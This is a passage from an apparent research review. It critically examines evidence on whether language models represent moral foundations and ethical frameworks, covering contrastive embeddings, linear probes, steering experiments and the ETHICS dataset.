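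The unsupervised model also started at a disadvantage. Park and colleagues trained it from the unsupervised version of SimCSE, whereas their off-the-shelf model was the supervised version, which had already learned from the human-written sentence pairs. So the difference in cluster purity (0.56 versus 0.45) doesn't show that training on the tweets made the space worse. The thesis reports a fairer comparison, of the unsupervised version before and after that training. Its average F1 over the ten moral labels and the nonmoral one barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.36.

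Park and colleagues obtained these scores by training a linear classifier on the vectors of about 2,600 of the held-out tweets at a time and testing it on the rest. They also trained BERT itself as a classifier, updating all its weights. The table shows each method's results and the approximate number of tweets whose labels it used.

| Method | Tweets with labels used in training | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
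| Off-the-shelf vectors, linear classifier | 2,600 | 0.39 |
| Unsupervised vectors, linear classifier | 2,600 | 0.36 |
| Supervised vectors, linear classifier | 18,500 | 0.57 |
| BERT, held-out tweets only | 2,600 | 0.56 |
| BERT, training and held-out tweets | 31,700 | 0.62 |

The supervised vectors give much better results than the other two, but they also had seven times as many labelled tweets. The comparison lacks a linear classifier trained on the off-the-shelf vectors with the same 18,500 tweets. If that classifier scored close to 0.57, it would mean that the foundations were already readable from the off-the-shelf vectors and that contrastive training only made them more prominent. BERT's score of 0.56 from 2,600 tweets suggests that a small number of labels can be enough to score well. Park and colleagues also chose their training settings by scores on this task, which may have inflated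 the results for the vectors they trained.

The unsupervised space contains information about the foundations even though it has no visible clusters. A linear classifier trained on its vectors reached an F1 of 0.50 for fairness and 0.57 for care. Only about 6% of the tweets are labelled fairness, so marking every tweet as fairness would give an F1 of about 0.12. The scores for purity and degradation were lower, at 0.14 and 0.15, but the classifier also had few examples of them to learn from. Only 72 of the held-out tweets were labelled purity.

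A classifier can detect a difference that is too small to determine the clusters, as in the introduction's invented example. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used labels to find a distinct direction for each moral foundation in the hidden states of newer models.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's, namely that labels were needed to make foundations the main way the space is organised. This organisation is useful because people can find texts with a similar concern by looking for nearby vectors. But the evidence does not show that the original vectors lacked information about the foundations, or that the model had to learn the distinction between them from the labels.

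Success with labels also doesn't show that MFT is the best set of categories. A contrastive model can learn to group texts by any label that the wording predicts, including a text's topic or platform. Park and colleagues tried one theory and one contrastive method, and they suggest testing others. Training on a rival set of moral categories, or on topics alone, would show whether the foundations are easier to learn than other ways of sorting the same tweets.

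Supervised contrastive training took about four minutes, while training BERT as an ordinary classifier on the same part of the corpus took nearly an hour. The resulting vectors can also be reused to search or compare texts. BERT was the better classifier, scoring 0.62 to 0.57, so the choice depends on whether a user needs to label texts or to search and compare them.

### Later work on contrastive embeddings

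Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, extended the idea to pictures. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, places images and captions in a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a dog". Condez and colleagues added a second part to its loss, which compares the similarity of an image and a text with the overlap between their moral labels:

target similarity = 2 × (labels in common / labels on either) − 1

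The target is 1 if an image and a caption have exactly the same labels, and −1 if they share none. If the image is labelled care and loyalty and the caption care and fairness, they share one label out of three, so the target is −1/3. This is more flexible than a triple, in which another tweet is either a positive or a negative, and it suits texts that involve several concerns.

To test the result, Condez and colleagues used each image to search for others that shared at least one of its labels. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is higher when relevant images appear nearer the top. Ordinary CLIP scored 42%. After further training on the moral images and captions without the labels, it scored 43%. The best version trained with the moral loss scored 72%. For text, the corresponding scores were 39%, 41% and 62%.

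Condez and colleagues say this agrees with the finding that moral pluralism usually requires explicit labels. They got a score of 54% for images without the moral loss, but only by swapping images and captions that had matching moral labels, so training still used the labels to choose pairs.

MoralCLIP shows less about separate foundations than these scores suggest. Two images count as a match if they share any label, so an image with virtue labels on several foundations will match many other pleasant images. A model could improve considerably just by separating virtue from vice. The silhouette coefficient rose to 0.11 at best, and Condez and colleagues calculated it only for virtue, vice and neutral groups.

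Most of the labels were also machine-generated. People had rated the images in one source, which supplied 2,401 of the 15,000 training pairs, and a classifier trained on those ratings labelled the rest. On a sample of 200 images, the classifier's chance-corrected agreement with the human majority was 0.45 for care but only 0.02 for authority. Labels made this way can evidently improve a model's scores, but it is unclear what the model learned from the authority labels.

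Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) used no human labels to train UniVaR, a representation of the values that language models express (*High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*). They trained it on eight models' answers to questions designed to bring out values, then tested it on 15 models in 25 languages. They report that writing style and traces of translation affect UniVaR less than other representations. This is some evidence that self-supervision can capture values. But it does not show that care and loyalty would separate without labels, because UniVaR describes the overall pattern of values in a model's answers, whereas Park and colleagues wanted to identify the concern in a single tweet.

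The word "contrastive" can also describe a dataset. *Steering Geometry* (2026) introduces nearly 26,000 questions for finding value directions inside language models. Each question has two answers, one that supports a value and one that is neutral. The 20 values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones apart. This pairing matches neither the "opposite" policy nor the "outside" policy described by Park and colleagues. A direction found from these pairs separates answers that express a value from answers that don't, but the pairs include no answers that reject the value, so they don't show where such answers should lie.

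## Are the foundations already separate inside language models?

Park and colleagues found that the moral foundations formed separate groups in a sentence encoder only after training with human labels. Later studies examined the hidden states of larger models, most with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and reported that these models had already learned the foundations from ordinary text.

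### Directions from short scenarios

Yu and colleagues studied seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model had a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions.

They started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write more in the same style, until they had over 200 for each foundation. In one new care vignette, a girl smirks when a stranger drops their phone on a train. Another 216 vignettes describe breaches of social convention that are not moral wrongs. Thirty-nine people rated a sample and found the new vignettes about as wrong as the originals (3.31 and 3.45 on a five-point scale).

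For each foundation, Yu and colleagues averaged the hidden states of its vignettes at a given layer and subtracted the average for the convention vignettes. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the foundation's direction at that layer. They then tested the directions on Reddit comments to which people had confidently given a single label. If the care direction captures care, for example, comments labelled care should score higher on it than a nonmoral baseline. This is a fairly demanding test because a direction that reflected only the style of the vignettes would not help distinguish the Reddit comments.

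### How large the separation is

In the base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation passed. Yu and colleagues measured separation as the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the distribution in the other, divided by the typical spread within the groups. This standardised distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was above 0.55 in every case.

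If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a distance of 0.16, at the low end, means that the curves overlap by 94%. Someone who used the scores to pick the labelled comment out of a pair would be right about 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. At 0.71, the overlap is 72% and the success rate about 69%. Authority had the highest median distance (0.39) and loyalty the lowest (0.24).

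Even these figures somewhat overstate the separation. For each combination, Yu and colleagues considered only layers where the labelled comments scored higher than the baseline, which is the expected direction, and reported the layer with the largest separation. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the labelled comments scored lower than the baseline in a third of the layers, on average. But a probe trained on Reddit comments would probably separate them better than directions taken from vignettes.

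### Moral content or a particular concern?

All 35 comparisons are between one foundation and a nonmoral baseline. A direction that detected any kind of moral content could succeed in all of them, so they don't show that a model distinguishes care from loyalty. Yu and colleagues' comparisons between pairs of foundations are better evidence of such distinctions.

The models separate some foundations fairly well and others hardly at all. In the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, the distance is 0.82 between purity and authority but only 0.07 between loyalty and authority. Purity is separate from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. Loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all 14, with distances between 0.06 and 0.27 even at the best layer. This pattern does not follow MFT's division into individualising and binding foundations.

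Yu and colleagues suggest that loyalty, authority and fairness lie close together because training rewards compliance. This might explain why the three are especially close in several instruct models, but loyalty and authority also nearly coincide in the base models, which have had no instruction training. Some of the overlap could come from the labels, since annotators often disagree about which concern dominates a text, although restricting the test to confident labels should have reduced this problem.

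### What instruction training changes

Instruction training changes the separation differently across models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance for care grew by 0.35, and in Mistral-7B the distance for purity grew by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five distances shrank, by between 0.09 and 0.34. In Llama-3.1-70B, none changed by more than 0.14. Yu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-trained versions at the layer where the base version did best, which favours the base version and may exaggerate some of the losses.

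The directions also became more consistent in the Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of layers where labelled comments scored below the baseline fell from 33% to 4%, and in Llama-3.1-70B it fell from 25% to 3%. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B still had frequent reversals in their middle layers.

### Sparse autoencoders

A direction such as the one for care may combine several narrower properties. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for them. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state h from a few of them:

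h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the features, f₁, f₂ and so on are the amounts of each, and b is a constant. Most of the amounts are zero. The autoencoder for the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features, but uses only 64 for each token.

This limit affects which features an autoencoder learns. In two dimensions, for example, the hidden state (3, 4) can be written as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which takes two features, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which takes one. If many texts have hidden states along the direction (0.6, 0.8), an autoencoder limited to a few features at a time will tend to learn that direction as a feature. Researchers hope such features will match properties people recognise, such as descriptions of injury.

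Yu and colleagues used existing autoencoders for four models. At each layer they examined, they picked the ten features with the highest cosine similarity to each foundation's direction. They ran 50,000 web documents through the models, collected the passages where each feature was strongest, and had GPT-5.1 describe what the passages had in common. Five people checked the features that GPT-5.1 linked to a foundation and corrected about 8%.

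Some of the care features are convincing. One responds to graphic accounts of suffering, such as a passage about maggots eating rabbits alive, and another to discussions of tragedies such as school shootings. The authority features are more doubtful. One responds to polite, expert-sounding answers to questions, and another to mentions of assistants, including the title "assistant professor". A feature linked to fairness responds to the strength of evidence in scientific studies. These last three features have more to do with expertise, job titles and research than with morality.

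The search found no clear loyalty feature. Yu and colleagues think this is because 50,000 documents were too few.

### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

To test whether the models use these directions, Yu and colleagues added them to the hidden state at the end of each item in a moral questionnaire, the MFQ-2. They varied the strength from −20% to +20% of the typical length of a hidden state at that layer. Answers run from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the five possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

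The researchers searched every layer of each model for one where the score for the steered foundation rose in roughly a straight line as steering strength increased, with the line accounting for at least 90% of the variation across seven strengths. They found at least one such layer in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

The effects are modest. For the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues report a slope of 1.42, so the strongest push would change the score by 1.42 × 0.2 = 0.28 points. Suppose the model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, for a score of 3.0. If steering changes these to 5%, 15%, 40%, 25% and 15%, the score rises to 3.3, but the most likely answer is still 3. Mistral-7B's slope was 2.62 in the instruct version and only 0.13 in the base version, but in the Qwen models, instruction training made steering less effective.

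The steering did little damage to the models' general ability, lowering scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 2.25 percentage points across the 11 models tested. Yu and colleagues also steered with the sum of the ten features closest to each direction. This had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself in 17 of 20 combinations, though it lowered MMLU scores by up to 3.45 points in the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B.

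These results are evidence that the directions affect the models' answers, but not that each affects only its own foundation. Adding the care direction might raise agreement with moral statements in general, or with any statement. Checking whether it also changes the scores for the other four foundations, and whether random directions have similar effects, would help settle this.

Yu and colleagues ran one test with a direction that contrasts two foundations, pointing from authority towards care. They expected it to strengthen values such as benevolence and weaken values such as tradition and conformity on a separate questionnaire. The change had the expected sign in 76% of 84 comparisons, where chance would give about 50%. Some of the changes were tiny, and two of the base models gave the wrong sign for nearly every value. Answers to a question about political views changed as expected in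 only 4 of 14 models.

### From one moral probe to six

Another series of experiments uses much simpler sentences and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes copies of these models saved during training, so researchers can see when a property becomes readable. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, using 240 pairs of sentences that differ by a single word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". After 4,000 steps of the model's training (rounds of adjustment to its parameters), the probe was already about 95% accurate, and it barely improved over the next 32,000 steps.

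Such a probe may only be detecting words like "betrayed". Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a younger brother or to humiliate him. The difference in these pairs became detectable after about 5,000 training steps, compared with 1,000 for the simple pairs. A program that only counted words still classified 63% of the sentences correctly. But a probe trained on three types of pair also worked on the fourth, which shared almost none of the key words, so the models' moral information goes beyond vocabulary.

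Probe accuracy also doesn't show how robust this information is. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the hidden states until the probe's accuracy dropped below 60%. A model trained further on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong" tolerated less noise than models trained further on ordinary text, although the probes were equally accurate. *Output Dilution* (2026), the next paper in the series, studies OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its 64 specialised sub-networks. All the sub-networks carried the moral signal, but their output was much weaker than in an ordinary OLMo model, so noise disrupted the signal more easily.

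A single moral probe can't show whether a model distinguishes care from loyalty. In the third paper, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty. Each used 40 sentence pairs, 32 for training and 8 for testing. The sentences were again simple, so a foundation's direction may partly reflect its typical verbs.

Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. With only 16 test sentences per foundation, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%. And since each probe separates its own foundation from neutral sentences, not from the other foundations, the accuracy says little about whether the foundations are distinct. For that, Reblitz-Richardson compared the probes' directions, and distinguished three possible outcomes:

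- Collapse: the cosines between directions are close to 1, so all six probes detect much the same thing.
- Isolation: the cosines are close to 0, so the directions have nothing in common.
- Integration: the cosines lie in between, so the directions differ but share a component.

The average cosine was 0.26, which Reblitz-Richardson counts as integration.

### What a cosine of 0.26 means

To interpret this number, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the procedure with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register (how formal a text is), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The neutral sentences made a large difference to the results.

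| Six concepts | Neutral sentences | Average cosine | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-moral | A matched set for each concept | 0.013 | 89° |
| Moral foundations | A matched set for each foundation | 0.26 | 75° |
| Non-moral | One set shared by all | 0.53 | 58° |

The moral directions have far more in common than the non-moral ones when each concept has its own neutral sentences. When all concepts use the same neutral sentences, however, unrelated concepts look more alike than the foundations do, because subtracting the same average from two concepts is enough to make their directions similar. Suppose that the averages for two concepts, a and b, and for the neutral sentences, n, all have length 1 and are at right angles. The two directions are a − n and b − n. Their dot product is n · n = 1, and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5.

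Yu and colleagues also subtracted the same convention vignettes from every foundation, so their five directions probably share a component. Reblitz-Richardson checked the OLMo result with 30 of the original vignettes and found average cosines of 0.42 to 0.62. But those directions also shared a neutral baseline, so unrelated concepts might have produced similar cosines.

The value of 0.26 also depends on the method. At the first layer, the probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.22, while directions found by subtracting averages had 0.41. Each probe also learned a direction in 2,048 dimensions from only 64 sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on random resamples of the same pairs, the new directions typically had a cosine of only about 0.8 with the originals.

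### Why five dimensions prove little

Reblitz-Richardson also counted how many principal components it takes to explain 90% of the variance among the six directions. It took five at every layer, but this does not show that the foundations are distinct, because six random directions also give five, as did the probes on an untrained model. The calculation first subtracts the average of the six directions, and six points can then span at most five dimensions, just as three points lie in a plane.

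The evidence against collapse is the average cosine, not the component count, which Reblitz-Richardson takes to rule it out. If six directions all had a cosine of 0.99 with one another, their small differences would be spread equally over five dimensions, each with 20% of the variance. Four components would explain only 80%, so the count would still be five.

The size of the shared component follows from that cosine. If k directions of length 1 all have the same cosine c with one another, the share of their squared length that lies along their common average is

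[1 + (k − 1)c] / k

For k = 6 and c = 0.26, the share is (1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6 = 2.3 / 6 = 0.38. For unrelated directions, c is 0 and the share is 1/6, or about 0.17. Reblitz-Richardson measured 0.379 for the foundations, almost exactly the formula's value, and points out that this is the average cosine in another form, not additional evidence. It is easier to picture, though, because it means that about 38% of a typical foundation's direction is shared and the other 62% comes from differences between foundations and estimation error.

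### Moral or emotional?

Sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more emotional than sentences about greeting someone. The shared component may therefore be emotional charge instead of morality, much as MoralDirection may measure pleasantness. The non-moral comparison includes sentiment as only one of its six concepts, so it can't show whether several kinds of emotional sentence would also share a component.

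Reblitz-Richardson names this as the missing control. The control would compare several kinds of emotional but non-moral sentences, such as descriptions of grief, fright and relief, with calm counterparts. For example, "The widow wept at the grave" might go with "The widow sat by the window". If the directions separating each kind from its counterparts had an average cosine near 0.26, emotion would probably explain the shared component. If the average were near 0.013, the case for a moral component would be much stronger.

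Yu and colleagues made a simpler check with VADER, a program that rates the sentiment of a text by its words. The loyalty vignettes averaged +0.21, the authority vignettes −0.19 and the convention vignettes +0.01, so the moral vignettes are not uniformly more negative than the convention ones. But the loyalty vignettes describe disloyal acts and still scored as positive, so VADER evidently doesn't measure how upsetting the events are.

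Emotion might also explain some of the differences between foundations. Violations of purity often cause disgust, while cruelty tends to cause pity or anger. The distance between purity and the other foundations in Yu and colleagues' models could partly reflect this difference in emotion.

### How the directions change during training

Reblitz-Richardson also followed the six probes through the first 36,000 steps of training.

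| Training step | Average cosine | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The shared component appears early in training, then shrinks slightly while accuracy stays level. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model first learns a general layout of moral concepts and then gradually separates them. The later decline fits this account, but the early rise is harder to interpret. A probe that barely beats guessing has a largely random direction, and random directions have cosines near 0, so the average cosine would rise as the probes became more reliable even if the underlying relations stayed the same.

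### Dilemmas between two foundations

If a model has separate directions for care and authority, a conflict between the two foundations might involve both directions. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson used 300 short dilemmas written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe to distinguish the dilemmas from neutral sentences.

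The two foundations' directions define a plane, and the test measures what share of the dilemma direction lies in it. For example, if the dilemma direction has length 1 and its coordinates along two perpendicular axes in the plane are 0.3 and 0.2, the share is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. The average share was 0.118 at the best layer for each pair, compared with 0.044 for planes defined by two unrelated foundations. Averaged over all layers, the shares were 0.091 and 0.039.

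Dilemmas therefore have more in common with the foundations they involve than with others, but about 88% of the dilemma direction lies outside the plane. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder represents the conflict itself, but it could also come from writing style or random error. The dilemmas are small stories, while the foundation sentences are short statements, and Reblitz-Richardson found that this difference in style accounts for much of the distance between the two sets of directions. Each dilemma probe also had only 16 training pairs, and random error in a direction falls almost entirely outside any given plane. Testing equally long stories that involve a single foundation and no conflict would show how much of the remainder is due to the conflict.

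### Layers, brains and wrongness

*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025) also found that linear methods can read the foundations from hidden states, most clearly in the middle layers. The study compared the models with human brain activity using representational similarity analysis, which measures how different each pair of items is in the model and in the brain, then checks whether the two sets of differences match. The closest match was between the middle layers and the posterior cingulate cortex, a region near the back of the brain. The same layers also predicted how wrong people judged acts to be.

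These results connect the models' representations to human responses, but emotional charge could again explain the connection. If some scenarios upset people more than others, both the brain and a language model might group them by how upsetting they are, and the same property could predict ratings of wrongness.

The layers where moral information is clearest vary between studies. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) also points to the middle layers, in English and Chinese. But Yu and colleagues found the clearest separation in the final layers of the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, while Reblitz-Richardson's probes were highly accurate from the first layer on. Yu and colleagues used the hidden state of the last token, while Reblitz-Richardson averaged over all tokens, which makes it easy to detect a telling word anywhere in the sentence.

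### Labels for the model and labels for the researcher

Yu and colleagues conclude that the foundations emerge from learning to predict text, whereas Park and colleagues conclude that self-supervision is not enough. Both can be right, because they asked different questions. The base models were trained without labels for which texts were about care or loyalty, but Yu and colleagues needed labelled vignettes to find the directions, and Reblitz-Richardson needed labelled sentences. Their results show that a researcher with labels can decode some of the differences between foundations. Park and colleagues asked whether the foundations would form visible groups without any labels.

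Reblitz-Richardson tested this too, by running clustering algorithms on the moral sentences' hidden states in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The match between clusters and foundations was at most 0.032, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The silhouette coefficient was between 0.06 and 0.08, close to the best value of 0.07 for dictionary words in Park and colleagues' off-the-shelf encoder. Both studies therefore found similarly little separation between the foundations, although OLMo is newer and larger than the encoder.

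Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the clusters reflect the shared moral component instead of the foundations. This seems unlikely, since every sentence in the test was moral, and a component they all share would not divide them into groups. The clusters more likely reflect subject matter or sentence structure.

Some early evidence also suggests that the OLMo model uses the directions. When Reblitz-Richardson removed a foundation's direction from the model's hidden states, its continuations of texts about that foundation worsened more than its continuations of other texts. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, though the largest changes came at strengths far outside the model's normal range. Reblitz-Richardson calls these checks preliminary because they include no comparison with random directions.

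The probes trained with labels also reached 100% accuracy on tense, grammatical number and the other non-moral concepts, so their success with MFT's categories does not show that those categories are special. The same is true of contrastive training.

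## Can duty-based reasoning be told apart from general approval?

The moral foundations describe what a moral text is about. A separate question is whether a model distinguishes kinds of moral reason, so that its hidden states differ between an act that breaks a duty and one that only turns out badly. A model that represented only general approval would put both acts at the same end of one scale. Most research on this question uses ETHICS, a collection of short everyday cases that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020).

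### What ETHICS tests

ETHICS has more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Paid workers wrote most of them, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded the ones people disagreed on.

| Part | What the answer settles | Illustration | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | Breaking into a building is wrong | 21,000 |
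| Deontology | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | What the neighbours do is no excuse for not walking a dog | 25,000 |
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | Red hair is no reason to reject a job applicant | 27,000 |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits what someone did | Knowingly keeping too much change is not "honest" | 40,000 |
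| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | Eating a sour apple beats eating a laundry pod | 23,000 pairs |

The deontology part has two kinds of item. In one, somebody gives a reason for not complying with a request. A person asked to walk a dog might reply that the neighbours don't walk theirs, that the dog is sick, or that it had a walk half an hour ago. Only the reply about the neighbours is unreasonable. The other kind names a role and a duty that supposedly comes with it. For example, a high school teacher should give students feedback but has no duty to cook them dinner.

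"Deontological knowledge" in these tests therefore means knowing which everyday obligations people recognise and what releases someone from them. This sense is richer than the early one, in which a low score for the verb "lie" was enough. But such knowledge is still compatible with any moral theory, as Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) argue in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* Rule utilitarians, who choose rules by their consequences, also need to know the rules. They differ from deontologists in how they justify a rule, which the items don't test. A utilitarian could reject the excuse about the neighbours because the dog still needs its walk, and accept the one about the recent walk because another would do the dog little good.

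Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also relabelled 100 items from each of the three parts named after moral theories. They found that 18% of the deontology items required only knowledge of what is physically impossible, and 8% needed more context. They disagreed with 19% of the utilitarianism labels. That part has a deeper problem because its labels are based on how pleasant a situation is for one person, while many utilitarians don't equate welfare with pleasure and all of them care about the total across everyone affected. A probe trained on these items may detect only pleasantness.

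Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out dilemmas, so the dataset has no cases like Transplant, on which deontologists and utilitarians disagree.

### Five probes and twenty-five tests

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained one linear probe on each part of ETHICS, in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned the labels of its own part. The deontology probe, for example, separates reasonable excuses from unreasonable ones rather than deontological texts from utilitarian ones. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the best accuracy on new items from the same part ranged from about 84% for utilitarianism to 95% for virtue.

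The researchers then tested every probe on all five parts, using a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The results were uneven. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe classified about 67% of the virtue items correctly, while the commonsense probe classified about 51% of the justice items correctly, barely better than guessing. If a model reduced ethics to a single good–bad axis, every probe should find that axis, whichever part it was trained on, and work about equally well on the others. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has distinct but overlapping representations for the different parts.

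The pattern also varied by model. In both sizes of Qwen, probes trained on other parts did badly on virtue items, while in a DeepSeek model the commonsense probe failed on all the other parts. In every model, the probes gave high-confidence predictions even where their accuracy was close to chance.

### When two probes disagree

Xu and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between the deontology and utilitarianism probes predicts unstable answers. Let p_d and p_u be the probabilities that the two probes give to a positive label, and let each probe's confidence be c = 2|p − 0.5|. The conflict score is

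C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

The score is high only when the two probabilities differ widely and both confidences are high. For example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 give confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, so the score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. If the second probability is 0.45 instead, its confidence drops to 0.1 and the score to 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05.

The researchers took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores and had three models answer each one ten times. They measured instability by how evenly the answers split between options A and B. Conflict correlated with instability at 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so it accounts for 8 to 13% of the variation in instability. This estimate is probably too high, because leaving out the middle half of the scenarios tends to strengthen a correlation.

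A preliminary check by Xu and colleagues suggested that difficult scenarios may cause both the conflict and the unstable answers. The meaning of the conflict is also unclear, because the utilitarianism probe learned to detect which of two situations is more pleasant. An excuse for not walking a dog includes no second situation to compare, so the probe's output for it can hardly be read as a utilitarian judgment.

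### Could the templates explain the uneven transfer?

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran two further checks and reported the results among its limitations. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, a probe's predictions for the original and reworded versions were only weakly correlated. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed how often a model preferred option A to option B, but did not make its ethical judgements more accurate. The probes had evidently learned a good deal about the wording and format of the prompts.

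The format differed between parts, because each part had its own question.

| Part | Question in the prompt | What a positive answer means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deontology | "Should this scenario occur?" | The excuse or duty is reasonable |
| Justice | "Is this scenario just?" | The treatment or claim is reasonable |
| Commonsense morality | "Is this morally acceptable?" | The act is acceptable |
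| Virtue ethics | "Does this behavior reflect this trait?" | The trait fits |
| Utilitarianism | "Which is preferable?" | Situation A is more pleasant |

In the virtue part of ETHICS, a positive answer means that a trait fits the behaviour, whether the behaviour is good or bad. Closing a lift door on someone who is running towards it is bad, but the right answer to whether it shows rudeness is yes. A model with a perfect good–bad axis and no other moral information would do badly on such items, so poor transfer to or from the virtue part is weak evidence against a single axis. Even the 67% may be unimpressive, because ETHICS gives each virtue scenario one fitting trait and four others. Unless Xu and colleagues rebalanced the test items, always answering no would be right about 80% of the time.

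The 51% is weaker evidence than it looks, even though commonsense and justice items both test something close to approval, because changing the question can shift every hidden state by a similar amount. Suppose a model has one good–bad direction. Under the commonsense question, acceptable acts score 3 on it and unacceptable acts −3, so the probe puts its boundary at 0. If the justice question adds 5 to every score, just cases score 8 and unjust ones score 2. The probe then labels all of them acceptable and is right half the time. Its confidence is high because every score is well above 0.

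One shared axis could therefore produce both the failed transfer and the misplaced confidence. It could also make transfer work in only one direction. If the scores under the second question were 13 and −3, the first probe would classify them perfectly. But a probe trained on the second set would put its boundary at 5 and classify everything in the first set as unacceptable.

Xu and colleagues argue that probes relying on surface cues would transfer evenly. That is true of cues shared by all five parts, but cues specific to each part would produce uneven transfer. The templates alone could therefore explain the result, although nobody has shown that they do. Researchers could help settle this by asking the same question about every item, or by keeping each probe's direction and resetting only its boundary for each new part. If the commonsense probe still scored close to 51% on justice items,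 the case for separate directions would be much stronger.

### Separating the framing from the verdict

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) addresses part of this problem by controlling the question. It pairs scenarios from three collections, ETHICS, Social Chemistry and Moral Stories, with two kinds of question. One kind typically states a rule and asks whether the act is acceptable given that rule. The other asks whether the act is acceptable "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Within each kind, the correct answer is permissive for half the training items and prohibitive for the other half.

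This balance means that the framing doesn't predict the verdict. Without it, a probe for rule framing might just detect disapproval, since people often cite rules to forbid things. Shi trained one probe for each property in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The framing direction's scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.98 with the framing and at most 0.03 with the verdict. The verdict direction's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the verdict and hardly at all with the framing. The correlation between the two sets of scores was below 0.04 in every model.

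This rules out the possibility that the models merely represent rule questions as stricter. But the experiment's design guarantees much of the independence. In Qwen2.5-7B, each direction follows its own label so closely that the two sets of scores could not have correlated above about 0.27. The near-zero cosines between non-moral concepts such as tense and topic in the OLMo experiments suggest that any two unrelated properties a probe can read would give a similar result. The framing is also explicit in the question, so a model only has to detect how the question is worded.

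### A perfect score and a list of keywords

Shi's framing probe classified every item in the main test set correctly, but so did classifiers that used only the words of the prompt. That test set shared its templates with the training data, so Shi wrote 32 more items with new wording.

| Method, tested on Qwen2.5-7B's prompts | Familiar templates | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on hidden states | 100% | 59.4% |
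| Trained classifier, single words | 100% | 50.0% |
| Trained classifier, words and word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
| Hand-written list of framing words | 87.9% | 75.0% |

The probe got 19 of the 32 new items right, and someone guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. It beat the stronger of the trained word classifiers by three items, or 9.4 percentage points. Shi reports this gap as 15.6 points, which is actually the gap to the weaker classifier. The simple keyword list got 24 right.

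Comparing any probe with a keyword-based classifier is a useful check. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), classifiers that used weighted word counts instead of a model's vectors reached an AUC of 0.90 for toxic text and 0.98 for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Similar scores from a probe on the same texts would be poor evidence that the model had formed a concept of either.

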